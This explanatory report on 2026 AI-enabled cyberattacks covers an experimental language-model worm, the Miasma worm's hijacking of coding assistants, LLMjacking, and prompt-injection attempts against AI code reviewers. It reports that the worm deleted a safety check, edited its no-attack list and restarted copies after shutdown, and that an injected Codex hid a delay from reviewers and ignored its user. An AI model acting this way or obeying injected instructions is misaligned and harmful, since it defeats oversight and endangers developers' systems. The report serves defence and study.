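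Repeated attempts made up for much of this unreliability. Different copies could try the same machine, and every copy could use a password that one of them had found.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. The researchers gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, some of which included instructions for exploiting them, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The worm did not discover the flaws itself, but it exploited them without retraining or a new version of its code. The ability to use newly published flaws this way could matter a great deal, because many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch.

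### Whether the worm could sustain itself

The researchers warn that a worm running on stolen hardware costs its creator nothing for each new infection, and that no provider can shut it down. The 15 main runs only partly support this warning. To save hardware, they used a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network, so the worm did not have to install its own model to keep spreading.

Guan and colleagues tested that step separately. They gave the worm administrator passwords for five machines with GPUs and had it try to install both the model and a new copy of itself. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). On the same machines, it started a copy without its own model in 30 of 32 attempts. Installing the model on stolen hardware is therefore feasible, but the main runs don't show how quickly the worm would spread if it had to get all its computing power that way.

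This probably affects the speed of the worm. A conventional worm tends to grow exponentially at first, because every new copy brings its own ability to attack. If each copy makes new ones at a rate $r$, one copy becomes

$$I(t)=e^{rt}$$

copies after time $t$. The Toronto worm grew roughly linearly at first and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. It took about five days to reach half the network. A likely reason is that each run had capacity for about ten model requests at a time, however many copies were waiting. A worm on stolen hardware would gain capacity only by taking over machines with large GPUs. Five of the 33 machines in the test had that role, while many offices have no such machine at all. There, the worm would need a connection to a model outside the network, which defenders could detect and cut.

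A separate experiment from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested more of the chain at once. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into a computer through a flawed web application, find login details, and install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model running on one GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, although it copied Qwen's parameters because it had no access to its own. The older Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6%. A successful copy could then attack another machine in the same way. The experiment covered only four types of flaw, but it makes it less likely that the Toronto result was due to one team's test network. The difference between the two Claude models suggests rapid progress.

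### Keeping the worm contained

The researchers ran the worm only inside virtual machines and enforced every important restriction from outside them. The host computers blocked traffic to the internet. When the worm tried to download software, a local server supplied stored copies so that the internet appeared to be available. The worm also could not start without a permit from a service on the host. This was mainly to prevent someone from accidentally launching it on an ordinary computer.

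The worm's behaviour showed why the outer restrictions were necessary. Its code listed addresses it must not attack, but it sometimes removed a machine from the list before targeting it. When a faulty safety check stopped new copies from starting, it deleted the check. In two runs it arranged for copies to restart after someone shut them down, although nobody had told it to. None of this let it out of the test network, because the restrictions that contained it were outside the software it could change.

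In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and shared them among its copies. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave of infections. They left this run out of their results. Removing nearly all copies of a real worm may likewise achieve little if the stolen passwords still work.

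To limit what others could copy, the researchers left out features that would have hidden the worm and withheld its code and important details of its design. They also told the Canadian government about the threat before publishing, and they plan to let vetted researchers apply for access.

### The warning and the doubts

Guan and colleagues write that self-sustaining cyber-threats driven by AI "are no longer theoretical". Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, told the New York Times that no single software fix can protect devices from such a worm (The Star, *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI*, 2026). David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not on the team, called the work a "wake-up call" (Mogensen, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, 2026). He added that defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses.

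Other experts doubt the worm would do nearly as well on a real network. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, told the New York Times that AI systems are unpredictable and clumsy, and their odd behaviour can set off security alarms. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet says real networks are messier than laboratory ones. He expects attackers to use AI for separate parts of an attack, such as choosing a weakness or stealing passwords, before they use a complete worm.

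The design of the test supports these doubts. Every machine had an exploitable weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus or other active security software. If only one in ten had been vulnerable, the network would have contained about three targets, and the worm would have wasted most of its model calls on the rest. The title of the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* is an overstatement if read to mean that the worm could enter any device, because the worm needs a weakness it can recognise and exploit.

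The worm reused passwords across many machines and opened unusual network connections, which monitoring software could have noticed. But the researchers chose not to hide it, so the experiment doesn't show how well a worm designed for stealth would avoid detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reasonably treats the results as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation.

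Familiar defences would still slow or stop such a worm. Dividing a network into segments limits which machines an infected one can reach, and cancelling stolen passwords closes a route that patching leaves open. No single patch is enough, but each one leaves the worm fewer ways in. Machines with large GPUs deserve particular protection because the worm needs them to run its model. Their owners can restrict who may log in and investigate any model they did not install.

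## The Miasma worm and the hijacking of coding assistants

The Toronto worm never left its test network, but in June 2026 a worm called Miasma spread among real software developers. Although Miasma is conventional malware, controlled by its own code rather than a language model, it planted configuration files that made coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code start it on their users' computers.

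Developers keep their projects in repositories, often on GitHub, Microsoft's hosting service. They also publish reusable code as packages, which others download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A program can make changes on a developer's behalf if it has a token, a secret string used in place of a password. Malware that steals one token may therefore be able to alter code that thousands of people download.

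### Descent from Shai-Hulud

iThome's *Miasma蠕蟲原始碼外洩，供應鏈攻擊工具包現身GitHub* (2026) traces Miasma back to Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025. Shai-Hulud infected packages, stole credentials from developers, and used them to infect more packages and repositories. A criminal group called TeamPCP later claimed to have written a successor, Mini Shai-Hulud, and published its source code in May 2026. Miasma followed within weeks. Microsoft's analysts described it as a lightly altered descendant of Mini Shai-Hulud, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Anyone could have adapted the published code, so it is hard to tell whether TeamPCP was also behind Miasma, as Jones (2026), in *GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections*, points out.

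Hive Security reports that Mini Shai-Hulud was already using start-up commands in Claude Code and Microsoft's code editor VS Code before Miasma, in a wave on 19 May that infected 323 npm packages. The same day, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package with about 417,000 downloads a month, to PyPI. They were removed in under two hours, but the contributor's account used in the attack appeared again in June.

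### The outbreak by date

Red Hat, a business software company, was the first known victim of Miasma. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), attackers took over a GitHub account through a malicious VS Code extension. On 29 May they used the account to insert code into Red Hat's packages and change configuration files so that other developers who opened the projects would be infected. On 1 June, 96 malicious versions of 32 packages appeared on npm in two bursts about three hours apart (Upwind's *Miasma*). The packages were components of a web interface, and Red Hat found none of the malicious versions in its released products.

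In the second wave, on 3 June, the attackers published at least 286 malicious versions of 57 packages in under two hours. Most of the packages belonged to a single maintainer. Security tools usually watch the scripts that npm runs during installation, so the attackers hid their command in a 157-byte build file that also takes effect then, according to StepSecurity, a software security company. The worm had also begun writing directly into GitHub repositories, where it could infect people who never installed a package.

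The worm reached Microsoft on 5 June. StepSecurity's Ashish Kurmi reconstructed the attack in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026). Someone used the contributor's account to push a commit, or saved change, to the durabletask repository. The description mentioned a code change, but the commit only added five files and did not change the source code. It was falsely dated March 2020, and a flag in the description stopped automated checks from running.

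Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. One of them held a tool that developers around the world use to deploy programs to Microsoft's cloud, so their deployments began to fail. A Microsoft representative blamed "an internal management issue". On 8 June the company told The Hacker News (2026) that it had removed repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content. By the next day all of them were back online (Toulas, 2026, *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*).

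Also around 8 June, copies of Miasma's source code began to appear on GitHub, probably published through stolen accounts. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* describes the code as a full toolkit with several ways to spread. The toolkit's documentation suggests that an AI coding agent helped write and maintain it, though the worm does not need AI to run. Publication made further variants likely. The campaign continued in late June, infecting more than 20 further npm packages, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code*.

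### What happened in 105 seconds

Many reports got the Microsoft incident wrong. In *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, Constantin (2026) treats all 73 repositories as victims of the worm, and The Hacker News also writes that the incident compromised 73 projects. Readers could easily conclude that Miasma infected 73 repositories in 105 seconds.

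The 105 seconds are the time GitHub took to disable the repositories. Kurmi checked each one and found that GitHub had blocked 39 of them in 38 seconds, paused for 56 seconds, and blocked the other 34 in 11 seconds. The malicious commit was already hours old by then. OpenSourceMalware published the first list in *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. It said only that GitHub had disabled the repositories, and called the link to Miasma circumstantial. Cloudsmith, a company that manages software packages, cited that report but wrote that 73 repositories were "compromised and subsequently disabled".

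Published evidence shows two of the 73 were infected. Kurmi documents the malicious commit in durabletask. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* lists the same repository and one other, a set of examples for fine-tuning language models, among 123 on GitHub that contained the worm's launch command. More of the 73 could have been infected, because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch (its main version) and Miasma often hid on other branches. Microsoft has not disclosed how many were affected, according to The National CIO Review's *Microsoft Disables Dozens of GitHub Repos After Security Breach*. GitHub may have blocked many of the others as a precaution because the stolen account could change them, but that is a guess.

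### How opening a project started the worm

Four of the five files added to durabletask were short configuration files for different tools. All four pointed to the fifth, a 4.6-megabyte program that contained the malware in disguised form. The table is based on SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code*.

| Tool | Effect of the planted file | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Runs a command when a session starts | The user trusts the folder |
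| Gemini CLI (Google) | Runs a command when a session starts | The user trusts the folder |
| VS Code | Runs a command when the folder opens | The user trusts the folder |
| Cursor | Adds an instruction to every conversation | The model follows the instruction |

Start-up commands have ordinary uses, such as checking that a developer has the right software versions. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the program surrounding the model runs them before the user types anything, so an attacker doesn't have to deceive the model. VS Code runs such commands without using an AI model.

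The exception was Cursor, an AI code editor, where the planted file contained a prompt injection that presented the malware as a necessary step in setting up the project. The worm started this way only if the model followed the injected instructions and ran the malware. How often that happened is unknown.

Developers who avoided AI tools could still be infected. In other infected repositories, the worm put its launch command where it would run when a developer tested a JavaScript project or installed the components of a PHP or Ruby project. Neither action triggers a trust prompt.

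### What Miasma stole and how it spread

Once running, Miasma searched for credentials that would give it access to other systems, including tokens for GitHub and the package registries, keys for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services, and the contents of password managers. The published code's documentation lists the functions for stealing from Microsoft's and Google's clouds as broken, although OpenSourceMalware had called them Miasma's main advance. An earlier or private version may have worked better.

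The worm encrypted what it found and uploaded it to public repositories it created, often in the victim's own GitHub account. It also received instructions by searching GitHub for commits with particular text. As with CLOSEDQUORUM, defenders had no dedicated server to block, because the worm used a service that developers need for their work.

With a stolen GitHub token, Miasma could plant the same launch files in every repository the token could change. It prioritised branches with changes awaiting review, because somebody was likely to open them soon. With a registry token, it could publish infected versions of the victim's packages. According to Tenable, it also added a start-up command to the settings of AI tools on the victim's computer, so it could run again even when the user opened a clean project. SafeDep counted 13 AI coding tools that the published code could target, while Dataminr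 counted 15.

The infections were hard to clean up. SafeDep rechecked its list of 123 repositories on 11 June, six days after publishing it, and found that 86 (70%) were still infected, 21 were clean, and 16 were no longer public. Many owners had cleaned the default branch but missed copies on other branches. Nearly all the malicious commits SafeDep catalogued used the name of a real maintainer, and many had old dates, so an owner who searched for recent changes by strangers would not have found them.

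### Attacks that use the assistant itself

In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a tool for building software. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*, their malware directed the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line tools already on a developer's computer to look for secrets. The attack compromised 2,180 GitHub accounts and exposed 7,200 repositories. Those totals cover the whole attack, so they don't show how much the AI tools contributed. An ordinary program can check the usual places for passwords, but a language model can also recognise one in a note or an oddly named file. The AI search would have failed wherever the model refused to carry it out.

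*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a demonstration in which researchers made OpenAI's coding agent Codex act against its user. They asked Codex to change the greeting printed by a small program written in Go, which used a library they had made malicious. When Codex built the program, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and overwrote AGENTS.md, a file that gives agents standing instructions for a project.

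Codex followed the new instructions. It made the program wait five minutes before doing anything and added a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay. The summary written for human reviewers left the delay out. The instructions also told Codex to ignore the user's request, and the greeting is unchanged in the published code, so a developer who ran this program would soon have noticed a problem. A real attacker could have let Codex complete the user's request and added something less obvious than a five-minute wait.

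NVIDIA reported the problem in July 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that it added little to the risk of malicious packages, which can already run code, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, and it is for theft from the computer where the package runs. But an attacker can also use the agent to fit a harmful change to whatever project it is working on and to describe that change misleadingly to the person who has to approve it.

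Better resistance to prompt injection would help against the attack on Codex and against Miasma's instruction to Cursor, but not against the start-up commands in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code.

### What the companies changed

The companies' documented response was mostly clean-up. Red Hat revoked the compromised tokens, removed the malicious packages and corrected the system that controls changes to its repositories. Microsoft restored its repositories after review and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded malicious content.

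In June 2026, Gemini CLI warned users again if a start-up command in a trusted folder changed, but Claude Code did not, according to SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code*. Since version 2.1.0, Claude Code had also run these commands without displaying anything. Showing the new command in a fresh warning would be a modest change for any of these tools and would address the weakness that Miasma exploited.

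### Trust prompts

A trust prompt can stop the worm before it starts. SafeDep explains that VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all ask the developer about an unfamiliar folder first, which is more precise than Kurmi's warning that the malware runs as soon as a developer opens the repository. However, developers see such prompts constantly and tend to accept them. A prompt may also show that a project has a start-up command without making clear that the command launches several megabytes of disguised code.

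The prompts protect a project's regular contributors least. Someone who worked on durabletask every week would have trusted its folder long before 5 June, and the malicious files would have arrived with a routine update. Regular contributors are also more likely to have tokens that can change the repository, which makes them the worm's most valuable victims. Claude Code skips the prompt when a script runs it without a person present.

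Developers can look for unexpected configuration files before opening a project, and reviewers can check changes to these files as they would changes to program code. Such a review would have worked well against the commit to durabletask, which contained nothing of substance besides configuration files, but someone has to review the commit before other people download it.

### Isolated environments

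An isolated environment, such as a virtual machine that contains only the project, lets the malware start but leaves it little to steal. This is probably the best protection against Miasma's theft of cloud keys and saved passwords, because it works even if the developer approves the wrong prompt. It fails if the developer connects the environment to their home folder or copies all their credentials into it.

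Isolation also has to withstand attempts to break it. On GitHub's build machines, the published version of Miasma tries to regain administrator rights by starting a container (a kind of lightweight virtual machine) with special privileges. An environment that lets programs start such containers offers much less protection than it appears to.

Restricting network access helps less than usual. Kurmi recommends blocking connections to the attackers' servers, which would have disrupted the May attack because that malware had to download its main program. But the June version needed no download, and it sent its stolen data through GitHub.

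In NVIDIA's demonstration, Codex ran in an isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off, but the attack still worked because the agent's changes are supposed to leave that environment and enter the project. NVIDIA recommends protecting instruction files from modification and using exact, checked versions of packages. It also suggests having security agents review other agents' changes, but a comment in the code had misled one AI summariser, so such reviews should not be the only check.

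### Narrow permissions

If a developer gives a coding agent access to only one repository, the worm can use a stolen token to spread only within that repository. SafeDep found nine infected repositories under each of two accounts, as one would expect if a single token gave access to all of a person's repositories. Narrow permissions limit an outbreak without ruling it out, because agents that write code need some permission to change it, unlike those that only answer questions about it.

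GitHub can also require a second person to approve each change. Such a rule on durabletask's main branch would have blocked a direct push from an ordinary contributor's account. But if the stolen token has administrator rights, Miasma tries to remove the rule temporarily, and otherwise it can write to branches that the rule doesn't cover. The rule therefore protects much better when few people have administrator rights and it covers every branch that others are likely to open.

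### Short-lived credentials

One of Miasma's victims, the maintainer of a popular JavaScript component, learned from GitHub's logs that the attackers had used a token created in January. He had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, but the old token still worked in June. GitHub can keep several tokens under one authorisation for an application, and he had never revoked that authorisation. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by June. An old token may also have still worked for the Microsoft account that attackers used in both May and June, although Kurmi notes that the worm could have stolen a fresh token in between, or that someone could have used another account and forged the contributor's name.

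Short-lived credentials did not protect Red Hat. It already published its packages with temporary tokens, which GitHub issues to an automated process when it runs. The attackers changed the process so that it requested a token for them. The malicious releases carried valid provenance records, according to ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks*, because Red Hat's own process had published them. A short lifetime prevents someone from using a token weeks later, but malware can use it within minutes, and if it controls the process, it can request another token each time the process runs.

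The order in which victims clean up matters, because Miasma can steal new passwords if they change them while it is still running. In some cases the worm also installs a program that deletes the user's home folder if anyone revokes the stolen token, but the attackers can keep using the token until it is revoked. The safest course is probably to shut down the infected computer, revoke the whole authorisation from a clean computer, and keep the infected one off until someone can remove the malware without starting it.

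## AI agents that take over other people's AI models

The cloud keys that Miasma stole can also give a thief access to language models, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to them through the same accounts. The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for this in May 2024, after attackers used stolen cloud credentials to run paid models. In the worst case Sysdig modelled, the victim's bill would be $46,000 a day. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a black market that was handling billions of stolen tokens by 2025. The term now also covers using a model on someone else's server without permission, which often requires no stolen key. In 2026, researchers found attackers using or trying to use such models to direct agents that break into other computers.

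### Why model servers are open to strangers

Many people run open-weight models on their own hardware with Ollama, the program that PromptLock used. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Owners can change one setting to reach the model from another machine, but Ollama then accepts requests from any address that can connect to it. It has no built-in password check, so without a firewall, strangers can use the model as freely as the owner.

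The widely repeated figure of 175,000 exposed Ollama servers comes from SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys. The Hacker News (2026) reported it in January. Scans over 293 days found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, a little over 30% of them in China. That total covers the whole period, not any single day, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts appeared more than 100 times and produced roughly three-quarters of all sightings. An attacker who needs a model for days would be most interested in a still smaller group of 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time, which means about 4,350 would be available at any moment, on average.

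Nearly half of the hosts (48%) advertised support for tool calling. In Ollama, this label means that the model can write a request for a tool in a form another program understands, but the program that contacted the server has to run the tool. SentinelOne takes the label as a sign that the hosts can execute code, but the figure is a better guide to how many servers could direct an attacker's agent than to how many would run an attacker's commands themselves.

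### How bots find them

A bot can find these servers without AI. Ollama uses the same port (a numbered network entrance) on every computer unless the owner changes it. The older and still very common type of internet address has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a bot that tries 100,000 a second can check that port on all of them in about 12 hours. When a server answers, the bot requests a list of its models. Between February and June 2026, honeypots run by Zenity Labs, the research team of an AI security company, recorded tens of thousands of such checks from hundreds of addresses. Techzine reports that attackers start trying to exploit a server within hours of it appearing in scan results.

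Some botnets (networks of hijacked computers) specifically look for AI servers. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes one that returns to networks where it has succeeded and avoids known honeypots, without human involvement. Four scripts control this behavior, so automation is not evidence that a language model directs an attack.

### What the thief gains

An agent that uses a stolen model usually runs its attack tools on a machine the attacker controls and relies on the stolen model only to choose each step.

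The most obvious gain is free computing. If an agent sends 20,000 tokens at each step to a commercial model that charges $3 per million, each step costs six cents and 100,000 steps cost $6,000. If the agent runs a model on a stranger's server instead, the server's owner pays for the electricity and wear. If it uses a stolen API key, the bill goes to the key's owner.

The thief also has no account for a provider to close. Google could disable the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX, but an open-weight model on a private server has no provider watching its use. The owner can disconnect the server, but the thief can then look for another. The thief doesn't have to give a name or a payment card, though the server can still record the IP address each request came from.

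Attackers have already directed agents at real targets this way. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes someone who connected Strix, a security-testing AI agent, to a hijacked model and pointed the agent at a French shopping site. The agent's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. In another case reported by Zenity Labs, an operator sent a large set of attack tools to what appeared to be an exposed model but gave the agent no target.

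### The agent that Symantec captured

In October 2026, the security company Symantec published the most ambitious design of this kind so far. It had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Such decoys can be cheap. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment in which an investigator disguised a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, as a powerful AI server.

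That summer, the operators of an attack agent mistook Symantec's decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions. Agent programs generally resend the instructions and tool descriptions at every step, because a language model does not retain earlier requests by itself. Anyone who uses a stolen model therefore reveals their plans to whoever runs the server.

The honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most were searches for usable models or exposed configuration files, or attempts to use stolen keys. Strangers probe such a server heavily, but very little of this traffic came from the captured agent.

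The instructions described about 74 tools, which the agent could use to scan the whole internet for targets, exploit flaws in common web software, copy databases, collect passwords and control a botnet. It was also supposed to install cryptocurrency-mining programs on the victims' computers. The instructions included text meant to override a commercial model's safeguards. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval, which would take nearly 12 days at ten seconds per step.

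The honeypot did not execute any of the tools, so Symantec captured the agent's design but not a completed attack. The operators allowed up to 100,000 steps, but nobody knows how many useful ones the agent could have taken before it got stuck. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* that the captured history contained three earlier attempts on a legal training site, where the agent found nothing to exploit. The agent had evidently run before, but there is no confirmed break-in.

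A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a disguised script. The script was written to install mining software and erase logs, apparently on camera servers. The honeypot recorded the script without running it.

Symantec's researchers acknowledge that none of the individual techniques is new, but they argue that combining them in one agent lets less skilled attackers run a broad campaign (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). That is plausible, but the capture isn't enough to confirm it. The Toronto worm's designers had to build a lot of supporting software to keep their model on track, and the worm still failed in more than half of its attempts to take over a machine.

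### A database stolen in May

Sysdig recorded a successful attack, though its researchers never saw the model behind it. On 10 May 2026, an attacker exploited a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser, to get into a server open to the internet. The attacker found two cloud credentials there and used them to retrieve a login key from Amazon's storage service for secrets. The attacker then used the key to open eight short sessions on a gateway server and copied an internal database in under two minutes.

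Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, says the whole attack took under an hour, but the published timeline runs from 18:23 to 19:32, about 69 minutes. Much of that was a pause before the attacker used the stolen cloud keys. Clark does not identify the victim or say whether it was a company or a decoy.

The break-in and the theft of cloud keys followed a pattern Sysdig had seen before, so the argument that an AI was in control rests mainly on 113 seconds of activity at the gateway. Speed alone would prove little, because scripts are fast too. Clark has to show that nobody wrote the commands in advance or chose them at the time.

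The best evidence is which tables the attacker tried to copy. Nothing on the gateway identified the application that used the database, but the attacker requested tables with names typical of Langflow, a program for building AI workflows. They also requested one called "credential", which no release of Langflow contains. Clark concludes that the attacker was guessing from general knowledge, as a language model would. The attacker could instead have read the names from a list of tables they had requested eight seconds earlier. But the command for that list, as Sysdig printed it, contains a quoting error that would have made it fail. If the printed command is exact, Clark's explanation is the better one.

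One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do." A finished script would rarely contain such a remark. A person might type it, but Clark considers this impossible because the attack was so fast and its sessions came from six addresses. However, a relay service can change the address automatically, and eight sessions in 113 seconds is about one every 14 seconds, which is slow enough for someone to paste in prepared text.

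The commands also seemed designed so that a program could read their results. They put separators between the results, cut off long lists and discarded error messages, which helps a model that can take in only a limited amount of text. The attacker used a password from one file in the next database command and picked a particular secret 20 seconds after receiving a list of them. A well-written script could do any of these things, and a person copying commands from a chatbot would leave some of the same traces. Together, these signs make an agent the most likely explanation for the sessions at the gateway, but they don't show that an AI chose the victim or found the way in.

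A defender can also test for AI more actively. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in a decoy server's responses. A script ignores such text, while a language model may follow it. They also timed the attackers' replies, because people respond more slowly than models. By January 2025 they had found eight possible AI agents among 8.1 million attacks. This count is too old to show how common such agents are now.

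### An attack program built on a stolen model in June

In June, by contrast, Sysdig could read the requests to the model. On 12 June, someone began using an exposed Ollama server to run an attack program. The session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the program ran again two days later for another six and a half.

The requests specified which decisions the model was supposed to make, so Clark didn't need to infer an AI's involvement from its behavior. The program divided an attack into stages. It had the model identify the target's software, match it to known flaws, write a test exploit, look for passwords in captured files and choose a way to gain more privileges. In a further stage, the model could select one action after another until it could run commands on the target.

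In one version of that stage, the model could only propose an attack, and ordinary code determined whether it had worked. This was sensible, because a language model may report success when it has failed. A person was also involved, at least to keep improving the program. New stages appeared during the first day, and the instructions for studying web pages went through three versions.

The program also told the model to treat anything it read on a target as data and never as instructions. Attackers' agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, and this precaution would make Reworr and Volkov's trap less likely to work.

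All the targets were on private networks. They included two invented practice applications and addresses of the kind used by Hack The Box, a training service for hackers. Clark accepts that the program might have had a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was still theft. The June case is much stronger evidence than the May one that a model was making decisions, but it includes no attack on a real victim.

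The program also requested three commercial models by name, which an Ollama server would not have. Its developer had probably switched from paid services to a free one without changing all the settings.

### A bot that tried to mislead an AI reviewer

An attacker can also use prompt injection to take over a model already working as someone's agent. In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw tried this while attacking automated workflows in open-source projects. Many projects run these workflows when a stranger proposes a change, and some workflows have permission to alter the project.

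*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) documents a bot's two attempts to take over Claude Code, which a project called ambient-code used to review proposed changes. The bot first proposed a change that replaced the project's file of standing instructions for Claude with one telling it to alter the project's front page and post a false approval. The workflow loaded the new file as if the project's developers had written it. Claude recognised the prompt injection, refused to follow it and began its review with a warning. The bot then disguised its instructions as ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused again and recommended that the developers reject the change, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

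*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes a similar experience at the software monitoring company Datadog, which uses a Claude-based workflow to sort incoming reports. The bot submitted two reports containing injected instructions, and Claude ignored the instructions in both. The logs therefore show four refusals in two organisations.

Four refusals are weak evidence that such a reviewer is safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the chance is 58.4% with only ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance $p$ of success on one attempt would follow from

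$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.584$$

which gives about 8.4% for Haiku. Even that much weaker model would refuse four attempts in a row about 70% of the time. (Neither figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that ambient-code used.)

Other defences helped besides Claude's detection, which Sharma calls the only one that held. At ambient-code, the reviewer could run only a few commands for reading and commenting, so if it had obeyed, it could have posted the false approval but not changed the front page. At Datadog, the bot got its code to run in a different workflow that didn't use AI, and it saved a harmless change on a new branch, but Datadog's rules kept it away from the main branch.

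The bot did most of its damage without misleading any AI. At Trivy, a widely used security scanner, it stole a token through a badly configured workflow. Someone then used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious editor extension. Sharma's article gives inconsistent totals for successful attacks, ranging from four to six. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) lists three projects in which the bot's code definitely ran, and Datadog's own account adds a fourth.

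It is less certain that hackerbot-claw was itself an AI. Its profile described it as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but Pillar Security treats this only as a claim, and Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Unlike Sysdig in June, neither Pillar Security nor Cohen could see the attacker's requests to its model.

Microsoft (2026) later found a flaw in the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub workflows. Its command line could not access the workflow's secret keys, but its file-reading tool could, so a single successful injection might have exposed them. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, but it shows why a reviewer that reads strangers' text should have no access to secrets.

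### Protecting a model server

The owner of a model server can interrupt LLMjacking at several points with ordinary precautions.

| Step in the attack | Closed port | Authentication | Spending limit | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bot finds the server | Prevents it | Little effect | No effect | May record the scan |
| An agent uses the model | Prevents it from outside | Prevents it without a valid key | Limits the amount | Can reveal it |
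| The agent attacks others | Denies it this model | Denies it this model | Limits the number of steps | Can reveal the plan |

Closing the port is the simplest and most effective of these. Clark recommends that owners let the server accept connections only from its own computer or an internal network, and scan their addresses for open model ports as an attacker would. Closing the port doesn't protect the model from an intruder already inside the network, such as a worm on an infected laptop. It also doesn't help a company whose key to a commercial service has been stolen, because that service has to be reachable from the internet.

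Authentication lets staff use the model from outside. Since Ollama has none, the owner has to add a separate program that checks each request before it reaches Ollama. An attacker who guesses or steals a key can still pass this check. One of Zenity's decoys used a default placeholder key, and an attacker used it to connect a coding agent. Attackers also tried stolen keys on Symantec's honeypot. Keys that expire quickly are less useful to thieves, and OffSeq's *LLMjacking* includes them in its summary of Kaspersky's advice, along with usage quotas and lists of permitted addresses.

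A spending limit reduces the loss but doesn't prevent the theft. With a limit of $100 a day, Sysdig's worst case of $46,000 would shrink by more than 99%, but the thief would still get $100 worth of computing every day. A privately run model produces no bill for each request, so its owner needs a quota on requests instead. The June program made hundreds of requests per attack. If the quota were 50 an hour, an attack that needed 300 would take six hours. However, a thief who uses up a strict quota locks out the legitimate users.

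Monitoring works best if the owner records the text of requests, which can contain the attacker's whole plan. This text may also contain private conversations, which the owner then has to protect. Watching the server's network traffic is much less informative because the agent's tools run elsewhere. The owner sees only requests arriving and replies leaving, while the break-ins come from another address. Blocking the thief's address helps only briefly at best, since the operator of the June program used four addresses.

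A more basic problem, Clark points out, is that an owner who doesn't know a server is open to the internet probably isn't reading its logs and may notice only that the computer is unusually busy. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for closing the port.

None of these measures would have helped the victim of the May intrusion, because the attacker's model ran elsewhere. The victim needed an updated copy of marimo, and cloud credentials that could not retrieve the login key to another server.

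## The race between automated attack and automated repair

Most software flaws, like the one in marimo, go through the same sequence. Somebody finds the flaw, the developer confirms it and releases a patch (a corrected version of the code), and users install the patch. To attack, someone needs an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and a machine that still has the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the developer knows about it. In 2026 attackers and defenders both used AI to speed up their side of this sequence.

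### Exploits written with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication (the extra check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a browser. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. Google warned the tool's developer and may have prevented the attack.

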